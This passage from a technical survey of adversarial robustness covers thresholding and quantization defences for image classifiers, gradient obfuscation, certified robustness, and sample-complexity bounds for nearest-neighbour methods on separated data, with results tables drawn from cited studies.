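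A neural network has no such simple score, but one can still check it image by image. Chen and colleagues list every thresholded image that the adversary can reach and test whether the network labels all of them correctly. With m coordinates in the band, the adversary can reach 2^m thresholded images. In the median MNIST image, an attack can move 47 of the 784 pixels across the cut-off, which gives about 140 trillion images to test. The test is therefore practical only when m is small.

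*Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) describes discretization as reducing the adversary's effective number of actions. This reduction is relevant to the bound for RERM on finite perturbation sets, which grows with the logarithm of the set's size K. After thresholding, K is at most 2^m, so ln K is at most 0.69m. If the band is empty, K is 1 and the extra factor disappears.

### Where the argument fails

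Gaussian coordinates leave no empty band around zero. In the earlier example with σ = 5 and ε = 0.5, about 7.8% of the coordinates, or roughly 780 of 10,000, lie within ε of zero. Thresholding at zero and learning from one example gives a mean score of about 250 with a standard deviation of 100, so the error without an attack is about 0.6%. An adversary can flip every coordinate in the band that supports the correct label, which lowers the mean score to about −530 and makes the classifier wrong on nearly every input. Fewer values would lie near a cut-off far from zero, but almost all coordinates would fall on the same side of it, so thresholding would discard most of the signal. With weights equal to the true signs of θ, the thresholded classifier would keep a mean score of about 800 under attack, but learning those signs takes more data. The Gaussian lower bound of Schmidt and colleagues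 holds for every learning algorithm, including those that threshold, so no choice of cut-off can remove the need for extra samples.

Thresholding fails against attacks that flip a few pixels from one value to the other, even on perfectly binary data. If the adversary turns a −1 into a +1, the new value is as far from the cut-off as the old one, and T leaves it in place. In the worked example, about 200 flips cancel the mean score of the one-example classifier, while the best weights withstand nearly 1,000, so accurate weights, and therefore more examples, matter again. Beyond about 1,000 flips, or τd, no classifier does better than guessing. The adversary can flip, with probability 1/6, each coordinate that matches the corner of its class. This makes every coordinate a fair coin toss in both classes.

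*Binary Classification Under ℓ0 Attacks for General Noise Distribution* (2022) found a similar transition in a related model. A suitable classifier does as well in high dimension as if there were no attack when the adversary can change fewer than about √d coordinates, but no classifier beats guessing when it can change more. The exact transition point depends on signal strength. Some other binary problems become much harder to learn once the adversary can flip bits. Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues (2019) showed this in *On the Hardness of Robust Classification* for rules that require every bit in some unknown set to be 1.

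A Euclidean adversary can also flip coordinates if its budget is large enough. A coordinate at ±1 has to move by 1 to reach the cut-off, so a budget of r can flip about r² coordinates. Below r = 1 the adversary can flip none, and the original proof still holds. The one-example classifier with thresholding fails near r = √200 ≈ 14, and the version with the best weights fails near r = 32, so one example is too few for radii between these two values.

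Thresholding still helps in this example, because without it the same two classifiers fail near r = 4 and r = 20, but it may not help elsewhere. Once a coordinate reaches the cut-off, thresholding turns a change of 1 into a change of 2, so an attack that concentrates on a few influential coordinates has twice the effect. In *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST* (2018), Schott, Rauber and colleagues found that thresholding MNIST images roughly quadrupled the typical sup-norm perturbation needed to fool a network but slightly reduced the Euclidean one.

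## Thresholding and quantizing real images

If MNIST resembles the Bernoulli model, a network that thresholds its input should need fewer training images to become robust. Thresholding should help little on CIFAR-10, whose colour values are spread from 0 to 1. Schmidt and colleagues tested both predictions by changing the network, and later experiments changed the images to make them more or less binary.

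### A thresholding layer

Schmidt and colleagues first measured how accuracy grows with the size of the training set. They drew random, class-balanced subsets of each dataset, with each larger subset containing the smaller ones. They trained networks on each subset, attacked them with 20 gradient steps in the sup-norm, and kept the best result for each subset size and test radius. On MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN (more than 600,000 images of house numbers), networks needed many more training images to reach a given accuracy under attack than without an attack.

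They then repeated the MNIST runs with a different first layer. It has no trainable weights and outputs two numbers for each pixel value x, ReLU(x − ε) and ReLU(x − (1 − ε)), where ReLU(t) is t when t is positive and 0 otherwise. With ε = 0.1, a black pixel (x = 0) gives 0 and 0, and still does after any change of up to 0.1. A white pixel (x = 1) gives 0.9 and 0.1, which an attack can lower to 0.8 and 0. The layer therefore removes every perturbation of a black pixel but passes on perturbations of a white one, which the rest of the network has to tolerate. Coutinho, Vargas and colleagues (2026), in *Binarization as an Attack Surface in Weightless Neural Networks*, found that 81% of the pixels in MNIST test images are black (exactly 0).

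With this layer, the networks needed significantly fewer MNIST images to reach good robust accuracy. Schmidt and colleagues plotted the gain as curves but did not tabulate it. At radius 0.1, adding the layer brought robust accuracy close to the best then known, with no other change to the architecture or training. The original network could have learned the same filters, so the layer adds no capacity. On CIFAR-10, similar layers made no significant difference.

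Networks trained adversarially on MNIST learn such filters. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Madry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) found that the first layer of their robust networks used only 3 of its 32 filters. Each of the three had a single non-zero weight, so the layer passed on three copies of the image, thresholded at different values. They also tried to build these filters into a network by hand, without adversarial training, but failed. Schmidt and colleagues succeeded at radius 0.1, which is an easier task than the usual MNIST radius of 0.3.

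The number of such filters is a poor indicator of how robust a network is. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) reports many of them in a robust MNIST network but finds no consistent relation between their number and performance.

### Rounding before classification

Chen and colleagues rounded pixels to a few levels on five datasets and attacked the networks with full knowledge of the rounding. The table shows some of their results for networks retrained on rounded images. Each cell gives the accuracy without rounding, then with rounding.

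| Dataset and radius | Training | Levels | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | ordinary | 2 | 99.2% → 99.1% | 0% → 80.9% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | adversarial | 2 | 98.4% → 98.5% | 92.7% → 92.9% |
| Fashion-MNIST, 0.1 | ordinary | 2 | 91.2% → 86.4% | 0% → 41.4% |
| Fashion-MNIST, 0.1 | adversarial | 2 | 86.3% → 86.2% | 71.5% → 70.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | adversarial | 2 | 87.3% → 78.4% | 45.5% → 38.3% |
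| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | adversarial | 8 | 87.3% → 87.2% | 45.5% → 46.9% |
| Traffic signs, 8/255 | adversarial | 16 | 94.1% → 95.0% | 74.3% → 76.7% |

Rounding gave an ordinary MNIST network most of the robustness that adversarial training gives. It did about half as well on Fashion-MNIST, a set of grey-scale clothing pictures in the same format. On CIFAR-10 and the traffic signs, it improved on adversarial training by at most a few points, and rounding to two levels made the CIFAR-10 network worse on both measures.

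Evenly spaced levels might be a poor choice, so Chen and colleagues also fitted the levels to the data. Their method takes the most common pixel value as the first level, discards all values within a set distance of it, and repeats. With 300 colours chosen this way, the adversarially retrained CIFAR-10 network reached 46.6% robust accuracy, no better than with eight even levels per colour channel.

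MNIST pixel values form two well-separated clusters, as the method requires, but the CIFAR-10 training images contain about 4 million distinct colours with no visible gaps between them. Rounding to a few levels therefore merges colours that the classifier needs to tell apart, and rounding to many levels leaves most pixels close to a boundary between levels. With 300 colours, an attack can turn the median CIFAR-10 image into roughly 300^276 different rounded images.

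Rounding also did not solve the generalization problem. After adversarial retraining on CIFAR-10 images reduced to 50 colours, the network had a robust accuracy of nearly 100% on the training images and at most 50% on the test images.

### Changing the images

In *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions*, Ding, Lui and colleagues (2019) altered whole datasets, then trained and attacked networks on the altered images. In the rounding experiments, the images are altered after the attack instead. Altering the whole dataset first is close to a controlled test of the theory, because the distribution of pixel values changes while the images keep their labels and nearly all their content.

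They made MNIST less binary by smoothing. Each pixel takes the larger of its own value and the average over a small square around it, which surrounds the pen strokes with grey. They made CIFAR-10 more binary by saturation, which replaces each value x with

sign(2x − 1) · |2x − 1|^(2/p) / 2 + 1/2.

The transformation leaves pixel values unchanged at p = 2. Larger p pushes them towards 0 or 1. At p = 8, for example, 0.6 becomes 0.83, and at p = ∞ every value becomes exactly 0 or 1. The attack radius was 0.3 on MNIST and 8/255 on CIFAR-10 throughout.

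| Images | Standard accuracy, ordinary training | Standard accuracy, adversarial training | Robust accuracy, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, binarized | 98.5% | 98.9% | 98.1% |
| MNIST, original | 99.3% | 99.2% | 95.1% |
| MNIST, smoothed over 5 × 5 pixels | 99.0% | 98.7% | 89.6% |
| MNIST, smoothed over 8 × 8 pixels | 99.0% | 97.9% | 83.1% |
| CIFAR-10, p = 1 | 93.8% | 77.5% | 33.0% |
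| CIFAR-10, original (p = 2) | 95.0% | 85.4% | 43.2% |
| CIFAR-10, p = 4 | 93.8% | 80.4% | 64.0% |
| CIFAR-10, p = 8 | 93.3% | 80.4% | 78.1% |
| CIFAR-10, p = 16 | 92.9% | 79.9% | 79.4% |
| CIFAR-10, binary (p = ∞) | 80.3% | 80.0% | 79.7% |

Smoothing MNIST barely lowers the accuracy of an ordinarily trained network, but it lowers robust accuracy by 12 points. Saturating CIFAR-10 up to p = 16 lowers an ordinarily trained network's accuracy by about 2 points and raises robust accuracy by 36. On the fully binary versions of both datasets, robust accuracy is within 0.6 points of what ordinary training achieves without an attack. The theory predicts this, since thresholding undoes any attack on binary data at these radii.

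Thresholding also explains the rows for p = 8 and p = 16. Original CIFAR-10 values are multiples of 1/255, so none is exactly 1/2, and the closest are 127/255 and 128/255. At p = 8, saturation moves these two values to about 32/255 from 1/2, much farther than the adversary can shift a pixel. Putting a threshold at 1/2 in front of the network that ordinary training produces on binary images would therefore give a robust accuracy of 80.3% at p = 8 and at every larger p. Adversarial training came within about 2 points of this figure.

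At p = 4, adversarial training did much worse than the thresholded network. The two middle values lie 7.98/255 from the cut-off, so the thresholded network would keep its 80.3% accuracy at any radius just below that. Adversarial training reached 64.0% at 8/255. It failed to find a more robust classifier that was available, and a lack of data can't be the reason, because the same training images are enough for the thresholded network.

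Rounding CIFAR-10 to two levels per colour channel produces the same binary images as setting p = ∞, and ordinary networks in the two studies have nearly the same standard accuracy on them, 80.4% and 80.3%. Robust accuracy is 79.7% if the adversary acts after the rounding but 38.3% if it acts before, although the classifier receives binary images in both cases. Most of this 41-point difference presumably comes from the values between 120/255 and 135/255, which an adversary can push across the cut-off before rounding.

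Saturation also changes the effect of a fixed-radius attack. It pulls values near the middle far apart, which weakens the adversary there, and squeezes light shades together. Values of 0.85 and 0.95 differ by about 25/255 in the original image but by less than 8/255 at p = 8, so the adversary can turn one into the other. This may be why robust accuracy levels off near 80% while ordinary networks, which can still use those shades, stay near 93%. The experiment shows that binary pixel values make robustness easier at a fixed radius, but part of the gain comes from weakening the attack relative to the original image.

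Ding and colleagues found that two other explanations didn't account for the results. One was that binary images lie at the corners of the allowed range, which leaves the adversary less room, but letting attacks go outside the range barely changed the results. The other was that binary images have greater distances between classes. But when they reduced the contrast of binarized MNIST until its classes were as close together as those of MNIST smoothed over 5 × 5 pixels, robust accuracy was still 98.5%, against 89.6% for the smoothed images. The theory accounts for this difference. The reduced-contrast images have values of about 0.1 and 0.9, so a cut-off at 0.5 still withstands a change of 0.3, while smoothing leaves many values close enough to any cut-off for such a change to move them across it.

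They also varied the number of training images from 1,000 up to the full set. On the MNIST variants, robust accuracy stopped rising at about 27,000 images. On the CIFAR-10 variants it was still rising at the full 50,000, even for the binary version. Ding and colleagues found it puzzling that two binary datasets should differ in this way. The Bernoulli result does not rule it out, because thresholding only makes robust learning as easy as standard learning on the same data, and standard learning is harder on binary CIFAR-10 than on binary MNIST. The training accuracies fit this reading:

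| Images | Ordinary training, unaltered images: training set / test set | Adversarial training, attacked images: training set / test set |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, original | 100% / 95.0% | 90.3% / 43.2% |
| CIFAR-10, binary | 99.9% / 80.3% | 99.9% / 79.7% |

On the original images, the drop from training to test accuracy is 5 points for ordinary learning and 47 for robust learning. On the binary images it is about 20 points for both. Binarization removed the extra difficulty of generalizing robustly and made ordinary generalization harder.

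### Hidden gradients and real guarantees

A rounding step is flat almost everywhere, so its gradient is zero and gives a gradient attack no direction to follow. Robust accuracy measured with such an attack can be high only because the attack fails. The best-known case is thermometer encoding, which compares each pixel value with a series of increasing thresholds and records each result as a bit. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Combined with adversarial training, thermometer encoding had a reported robust accuracy of 80% on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 0.031.

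Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, reproduced that figure with the original attack, then used a stronger one that runs the real network forwards but replaces the rounding step with a smooth approximation when computing gradients. Against this attack, thermometer encoding alone gave no measurable improvement over an ordinary network. Combined with adversarial training, it did worse than adversarial training alone, which gave 50% accuracy.

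A zero gradient is misleading unless the thresholded or quantized output is constant over the whole perturbation set. Counting the pixel values within ε of a cut-off tests this without running an attack. If pixel values were spread evenly, about 62% of them, or roughly 1,900 of the 3,072 in a CIFAR-10 image, would lie within 0.031 of a cut-off in a ten-level thermometer encoding. On binary data with one cut-off in the middle, the count is zero, so thresholding does protect against these perturbations.

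Original MNIST lies in between. Chen and colleagues used their image-by-image check to prove that 96.4% of its test images keep their correct label under any attack of radius 0.1. The best certified figure they knew of from other methods was 94.2%. They could certify only 25% at radius 0.2 and 4% at 0.3, mainly because most images then had too many reachable versions to check.

Ding and colleagues trained networks with a method that gives a provable upper bound on the robust error at radius 0.3. The bound was 3.0% on binarized MNIST and 37.7% on the original. On the binarized images, putting a threshold in front of their ordinary network would have guaranteed a robust error of 1.5%, the same as that network's error on unperturbed images.

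Coutinho and colleagues give a certificate that needs no listing, for a classifier called WiSARD. WiSARD converts the image into bits, divides them into groups, and gives each class one point for every group whose pattern that class stored during training. An attack can alter only the groups containing a bit whose underlying value is close enough to the cut-off for the attack to push it across. If there are q such groups, the correct class can lose at most q points and a rival can gain at most q, so a lead of more than 2q is safe.

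Their experiments, from November 2026, show how much the placement of cut-offs matters. With a single cut-off at 0.5, an attack of radius 0.15 can change the bits of 2.9% of MNIST pixels. With four evenly spaced cut-offs the share is 10.3%, and with six it is 100%, because the attack can then push a black pixel past the lowest cut-off, at 1/7. Coutinho and colleagues built attacks on a substitute neural network and applied them to WiSARD. For one standard attack, the share of examples that fooled WiSARD, among those that fooled the substitute, rose from 7% with one cut-off to 40% with six.

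A related classifier, BTHOWeN, places its cut-offs where each pixel's values are most concentrated, which is the opposite of what the theory recommends. Random noise of ±0.1 reduced its accuracy from 95.2% to 10.1%, which is chance level for ten digits. With evenly spaced cut-offs, the same classifier scored 94.2% without noise and 94.3% with it.

Rounding is still used as a defence, partly because it breaks gradients. *QCLR* (2026), a method for recognizing human actions from the positions of body joints, rounds its inputs to steps of 0.1 and lists the broken gradient as a benefit. Joint positions vary continuously, so the exact guarantee for data on a grid does not apply. *Cross-Modal Backdoor Attack on Connector-based Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) reports that reducing the colour depth of images stopped helping once the attacker accounted for it.

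Some defences that simplify the input hold up better. *Keep It Real* (2025) tested image compression and found that models that relied on hidden gradients for protection failed against adapted attacks, while those that reconstructed realistic images lost only a little accuracy.

### Other kinds of perturbation

Even a valid guarantee covers only the norm it is stated for. Schott and colleagues attacked three MNIST networks with many methods and counted an image as robust only if every attack failed. The table gives each network's accuracy under these attacks.

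| Network | Sup-norm, 0.3 | Euclidean, 1.5 | Any 12 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0% | 8% | 19% |
| Ordinary, binarized input | 64% | 3% | 38% |
| Adversarially trained in the sup-norm | 88% | 35% | 0% |

Binarization made the network slightly less robust to Euclidean perturbations. It helped somewhat against changes to 12 pixels, while the adversarially trained network failed completely, typically after changes to only four. Measured robustness again depended heavily on the choice of attack. In the Euclidean norm, the binarized network kept 84% accuracy against one attack that uses no gradients, but 3% against the full set of attacks.

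Coutinho and colleagues found the same weakness in WiSARD with an attack that moves one pixel at a time just across the nearest cut-off. With a Euclidean budget of 3, twice what Schott and colleagues used, the attack succeeded on 62% of images with one cut-off per pixel and on 95% with six. Accuracy without an attack stayed between 94.5% and 95%. *Robustness Verification of Binary Neural Networks* (2026) also shows a binarized MNIST image whose predicted label changes after a few pixels flip.

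Thresholding can also make a classifier insensitive to changes that alter an image's true class. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019) describes an MNIST model that thresholds its input and so withstands sup-norm changes of up to about 0.5. Changes of that size can make a person read a different digit while the thresholded image stays the same, and the model confidently gives the old label. That answer is correct under the definition of robust error, which assumes that no allowed perturbation changes the true class. For MNIST, this assumption fails at radii near 0.5.

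## Separated classes and nearest-neighbour classifiers

Thresholding protects binary data because each coordinate has a gap between its two values that a small perturbation can't cross. Other data may have no gap in any single coordinate but still have empty space between classes. If that space is wide enough, a perfectly robust classifier exists. Nearest-neighbour methods eventually learn one, but they can need an enormous number of examples.

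### Why a robust classifier exists

Data are *r-separated* if any two points of different classes are at least 2r apart in the norm that limits the adversary. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, proved that such data always have a classifier that combines perfect accuracy with robustness. For two classes, let X₊ and X₋ be their supports, meaning the sets of inputs that can occur in each class. The classifier predicts the sign of

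f(x) = (dist(x, X₋) − dist(x, X₊)) / 2r,

where dist is the distance to the closest point of the set. In other words, it picks the class whose support is closer. Its robust error is zero at every perturbation radius ε below r, for the following reasons.

1. A positive input x has distance 0 from X₊ and at least 2r from X₋, so f(x) ≥ 1.
2. Moving x by ε changes each of the two distances by at most ε, so it changes f by at most 2ε/2r = ε/r. This makes f a *Lipschitz* function with constant 1/r: its value never changes by more than 1/r times the distance moved.
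3. Every perturbed input x′ therefore has f(x′) ≥ 1 − ε/r, which is positive. The same argument with the signs reversed covers negative inputs.

At ε = r the argument can fail, because a perturbed input may be equally far from both classes. With more than two classes, the classifier assigns each input to the class whose support is closest, and the proof is nearly the same.

Separation is also necessary for perfect robustness. If two points of different classes are at most 2ε apart, their midpoint lies in both perturbation sets, so any label for it is wrong for at least one of the points.

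The proof requires only that f have the correct sign and an absolute value of at least 1 on the data, and that it change slowly nearby. A neural network with both properties would be just as robust. Yang and colleagues found that the classes in standard image benchmarks are separated by more than the usual attack radii require, and they argue that robustness and accuracy therefore need not conflict on those benchmarks.

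The value of r depends on the norm, and so does the best decision boundary. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018), in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, give the example of two classes on concentric spheres, where the best boundary against Euclidean perturbations is the sphere halfway between them. If the radii are 1 and 2, this boundary withstands perturbations of up to 0.5. By their formula, the best boundary against sup-norm perturbations in 1,001 dimensions comes within a Euclidean distance of about 0.053 of the inner sphere. A classifier that learned the sup-norm boundary perfectly would therefore be easy to fool with small Euclidean perturbations.

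The existence theorem gives no information about sample size, since the proof takes the supports as known. Large distances between training examples don't settle the matter either. In the earlier Gaussian example with d = 10,000 and σ = 5, two examples of opposite classes typically lie about 29 apart in the sup-norm, while robustness at ε = 0.5 requires a distance of just over 1. Yet this is the model with the √d gap. (Strictly, the Gaussian classes are not separated for any r, because every input can occur in both, although close pairs are far too rare to turn up in a sample.)

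### Nearest neighbours, kernels and histograms

A learner that replaces the unknown supports with its training examples gets the one-nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each input the label of the closest training example. This classifier differs from the ideal one when trained on any finite sample, but the two agree in the limit as the examples fill the supports.

Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri (2020), in *When are Non-Parametric Methods Robust?*, asked which non-parametric methods become robust with enough data. They call a method *r-consistent* if, as the training data grows, its robust accuracy at any radius slightly below r approaches the best that any classifier could achieve at radius r, which is 100% on separated data.

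The theorem covers methods that label an input by a weighted vote of the training examples. On r-separated data, such a method is r-consistent if distant examples lose their influence as the training set grows. This must hold at every perturbed version of a typical input, including those in the empty space between classes. Stone's classical condition for standard accuracy concerns the weights only at unaltered inputs, so a method can satisfy it and still perform poorly in regions where no data occur.

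A k-nearest-neighbour classifier satisfies the stronger condition if k becomes a vanishing fraction of the training set as the set grows, so k = 1 works. Kernel classifiers, which give less weight to training examples farther from the input, also satisfy it if the weight falls faster than any power of the distance, as it does with a Gaussian kernel, and the kernel's width shrinks to zero as the training set grows.

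A classifier whose kernel decays slowly can fail to be robust. Suppose that 10% of the data are negative and sit at −1, while 90% are positive and sit at +1. Let an example at distance t have weight 1/(1 + t/h), with a width h that shrinks to zero. At −1, each negative example has weight 1 and each positive one almost none, so the standard error goes to zero. An adversary with radius 0.3 can move the input to −0.7. For small h, the total weight there is nearly proportional to 0.1/0.3 ≈ 0.33 for the negative examples and 0.9/1.7 ≈ 0.53 for the positive ones. The classifier therefore gives the wrong label however small h is, and its robust accuracy stays at 90%. With a Gaussian kernel, the closer examples would outweigh the others by a factor that grows as h shrinks.

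Histogram classifiers also fail. They start with one large cell, halve it along every axis, and keep splitting any cell that contains more than a certain number of training examples. Each cell takes the majority label of its examples, and an empty cell is negative by default. In Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri's one-dimensional example, the positive class is uniform on [0, 0.25], the negative class is uniform on [0.5, 1], and the two are equally common. The classes are 0.25 apart, so a robust classifier exists for any radius below 0.125.

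With enough data, the histogram creates a cell from 0.25 to 0.5. No example ever falls into this cell, so it is never split and keeps its negative label. The classifier labels every unaltered input correctly, but an adversary with radius 0.1 can push any positive input above 0.15 into the empty cell. These inputs make up 40% of the positive class and 20% of all inputs, so robust accuracy levels off at 80% however much data is added. If empty cells were labelled positive instead, negative inputs between 0.5 and 0.6 would become vulnerable, and robust accuracy would level off at 90%. A one-nearest-neighbour classifier puts its boundary near 0.375, midway between the classes, and eventually reaches 100% robust accuracy.

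In two dimensions the histogram can do even worse. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri tested both methods on half-moons, a synthetic dataset of two interleaved arcs, with a sup-norm attack of radius 0.1. As the training set grew, the robust accuracy of one nearest neighbour rose towards 1, while the histogram's converged to 0.5. They suggest this is probably because cells shrink as data accumulate, so every positive point ends up next to an empty cell, which the histogram labels negative.

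### Pruning data that overlap

Nearest-neighbour classifiers lose their robustness where the label is uncertain. Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri (2017), in *Analyzing the Robustness of Nearest Neighbors to Adversarial Examples*, proved that for any fixed k, the perturbation needed to change the prediction at such an input shrinks to zero as the training set grows. With k = 1, if inputs near x are positive 90% of the time, a large training set will contain a negative example extremely close to x, and the classifier will give the wrong label to points immediately around that example. Adding more data tends to bring the nearest negative example even closer to x.

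Letting more neighbours vote reduces the effect of such exceptions. Wang and colleagues showed that k-nearest neighbours becomes as robust as the most accurate possible classifier if k grows at least as fast as √(dn log n), where n is the number of training examples. For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, this formula gives about 41,000 neighbours before any constant factor, so most of the training set would vote on every image.

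The most accurate classifier is also the wrong target for robust learning if it is not robust. Suppose that inputs lie on a line and that the more likely label switches at intervals of r/4. An adversary with radius r can change the most accurate classifier's prediction at every input, so the classifier's robust accuracy is zero. A classifier that always gives the same label has a robust accuracy of about 1/2.

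*Robustness for Non-Parametric Classification* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) defined the *r-optimal classifier*, which has the highest possible robust accuracy at radius r. It uses one region per class, with the regions at least 2r apart and chosen to maximize the probability that a random example falls in its own class's region. The classifier gives each region's label to every point within r of that region.

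*Adversarial pruning* does the same with training examples. It keeps the largest subset in which examples of different classes are at least 2r apart, then trains any ordinary classifier on it. To find the subset, Yang and colleagues connect every pair of examples that have different labels and are less than 2r apart, then remove the fewest examples needed to eliminate all connections. For two classes, standard matching algorithms solve this problem exactly and quickly. For three or more classes it is NP-hard, but a greedy method removes at most twice as many examples as necessary. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri later proved that pruning followed by nearest neighbours, or by a kernel classifier whose kernel decays fast, converges to the highest possible robust accuracy on any distribution.

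The table shows some of Yang and colleagues' results for one nearest neighbour before and after pruning with r = 0.3, on features scaled from 0 to 1. They first reduced the images to 25 features. The last column gives the average sup-norm perturbation needed to change a correct prediction.

| Dataset | Training examples | Standard accuracy | Perturbation needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-moons | 2,000 → 1,144 | 92.0% → 84.0% | 0.058 → 0.161 |
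| MNIST, 1 against 7 | 13,007 → 11,128 | 97.5% → 96.5% | 0.070 → 0.097 |
| Fashion-MNIST, T-shirts against shirts | 12,000 → 7,348 | 80.0% → 76.5% | 0.029 → 0.075 |
| Cancer | 483 → 473 | 95.0% → 95.0% | 0.137 → 0.193 |
| Diabetes | 568 → 379 | 69.5% → 66.0% | 0.035 → 0.164 |

Pruning increased the perturbation needed on all nine datasets tested, by factors of 1.19 to 4.69. Adversarial training reduced it on eight. The choice of r matters greatly. On half-moons, r = 0.1 gave nearly the same robustness as r = 0.3 (0.151) while keeping 1,702 examples and 91.5% accuracy.

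Some of the gains are less impressive than they look. On the diabetes data, pruning with r = 0.5 leaves 370 examples, or 65% of the training set, and accuracy is again 66%. A classifier that almost always predicted the more common label would give similar numbers. It would also be very robust, because few perturbations could change its output.

The robustness figures are reliable because an exact attack exists for the one-nearest-neighbour classifier. The inputs closest to a given training example form a region with flat sides, and a linear program finds the smallest perturbation that reaches it. Searching all regions with a different label gives the true minimum. For the unpruned MNIST classifier, a general-purpose attack that only queries the classifier needed an average perturbation of 0.251, while the true minimum averaged 0.070.

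Other methods can outperform pruned nearest neighbours on small datasets. *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks* (Zhang, Peng and Yang, 2026) compared five methods on 569 breast tumours described by three features. Averaged over attack radii from 0 to 0.08, the test error was 8.9% for nearest neighbours with adversarial pruning and 9.6% for the earlier pruning method of Wang and colleagues. The error was 6.8% for an adversarially trained neural network and 6.4% for Zhang and colleagues' own method, which fits smooth functions to small regions of the input space.

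### How many examples nearest neighbours need

Consistency only describes what happens with unlimited data. For a finite training set on r-separated data, a simple distance comparison shows when one nearest neighbour withstands an attack. Let x be a new input, and let t be its distance to the closest training example of the same class. An adversary who moves x by ε can increase that distance to at most t + ε. Training examples of other classes started at least 2r away and remain at least 2r − ε away. The prediction is therefore correct whenever t + ε < 2r − ε, or

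t < 2(r − ε).

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell derived the same condition for classes that lie on curved surfaces, where r is the distance from the data to the boundary midway between the classes.

The remaining question is how many examples it takes before most new inputs have a neighbour that close. Suppose that N cells cover the support, each so small that any two points of different classes are in different cells and any two points in the same cell are less than 2(r − ε) apart. A new input is then safe if its cell contains at least one training example. If a cell has probability p, the chance that a new input falls into it while all n training examples miss it is p(1 − p)^n, which is at most p·e^(−np). The function s·e^(−s) is never larger than 1/e, so with s = np each cell contributes at most 1/(en). Adding up all N cells gives

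expected robust error ≤ N/(en).

About N/(e × error) examples are therefore enough. The bound holds however unevenly the data are spread over the cells, because common cells quickly receive an example and rare ones contribute little error.

*Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (Prach and Lampert, 2024) uses this argument for data in the unit cube [0, 1]^d. It assumes that some classifier is perfectly robust against sup-norm perturbations of size δ, so the classes are 2δ apart, and it seeks robustness at radius δ/2. The condition requires a neighbour within 2(δ − δ/2) = δ. Cells with side δ achieve this, and N = ⌈1/δ⌉^d of them cover the cube. For 99% robust accuracy, N/(e × 0.01) is about 36.8N, which gives the paper's bound of 37⌈1/δ⌉^d examples.

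The bound is finite for every separated distribution in the cube, but it grows rapidly with the ambient dimension. Even with the generous value δ = 1/2, it is about 38,000 examples for d = 10, 5 × 10³¹ for d = 100, and 10⁹²⁶ for the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image. Euclidean perturbations make it larger still, of order c^d·d^(d/2) for some constant c, because a cube with a given Euclidean diameter has sides √d times shorter.

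On binary data, a nearest-neighbour classifier can make poor use of the problem's structure. Any two different corners of the cube {0, 1}^d are exactly 1 apart in the sup-norm, so the data are separated with r = 1/2 if each corner has a fixed label. But a corner that is missing from the training set is equally far from every training example, so its nearest neighbours are no help in predicting its label. The training set therefore has to contain nearly every corner that occurs, whereas the thresholded rule in the Bernoulli model needed only one example.

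### The price of robustness for one nearest neighbour

The same argument gives a bound for standard learning. Without an adversary, ε is 0 and a neighbour within 2r is enough, so the cells can be larger. If the data fill a region of intrinsic dimension k, the number of cells needed is roughly proportional to (1/size)^k. Shrinking the cells from 2r to 2(r − ε) therefore multiplies the number of cells, and with it the bound on the number of examples, by

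(2r / 2(r − ε))^k = (1/(1 − ε/r))^k.

The one-dimensional example with the two intervals illustrates this factor. There r = 0.125 and ε = 0.1, so the factor is 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5. One positive example anywhere and one negative example between 0.5 and 0.75 are enough for zero standard error, and the chance that 17 training examples include both is above 99%. A positive example between 0.2 and 0.25 and a negative one between 0.5 and 0.55 are enough for zero robust error, because the boundary then lies between 0.35 and 0.4. Getting both with the same confidence takes 90 training examples, or 5.3 times as many.

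In higher dimensions the factor can be negligible or astronomical:

| ε/r | k = 1 | k = 10 | k = 100 | k = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.01 | 1.1 | 2.7 | 23,000 |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 2.9 | 38,000 | 6 × 10⁴⁵ |
| 0.2 | 1.25 | 9.3 | 5 × 10⁹ | about 10⁹⁷ |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1,024 | 10³⁰ | 10³⁰¹ |

For small ε/r, the factor is close to e^(kε/r). It stays below about 3 when ε is at most r/k, so the separation must be about k times the attack radius to keep the factor bounded as the dimension grows. A separation of several times the attack radius, which would seem ample in two or three dimensions, is too small when k is in the hundreds.

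This compares two upper bounds for one algorithm, so it does not establish the actual gap in sample complexity. The true ratio could be larger if another method reaches low standard error with far fewer examples than nearest neighbours. It could also be much smaller, for three reasons.

The distance comparison assumes the worst case, in which the perturbation moves the input directly away from the nearest example of its own class and directly towards an example of another class. These are the same direction on a line, but they are usually close to perpendicular in a high-dimensional space with Euclidean distance. A nearest-neighbour classifier may then be robust even when the nearest example of the input's own class is farther away than 2(r − ε).

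The factor also depends on the assumption that the data fill a continuous region. Consider N equally likely points, all at least 2r apart, with labels chosen by independent coin flips. After n training examples, the probability that a new input is a point the learner hasn't seen is (1 − 1/N)^n. The learner has no information about the label of an unseen point, so its expected standard error is at least half this probability. A one-nearest-neighbour classifier is correct on every seen point under any attack of radius below r, so its expected robust error is at most this probability. To reach an error of 1% in any dimension, standard learning needs about 3.9N examples and robust learning needs at most about 4.6N, which is 18% more.

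Finally, a learner with suitable prior knowledge may not need a nearby example. Two such cases are the thresholded rule for Bernoulli data and linear classifiers on data with a wide margin.

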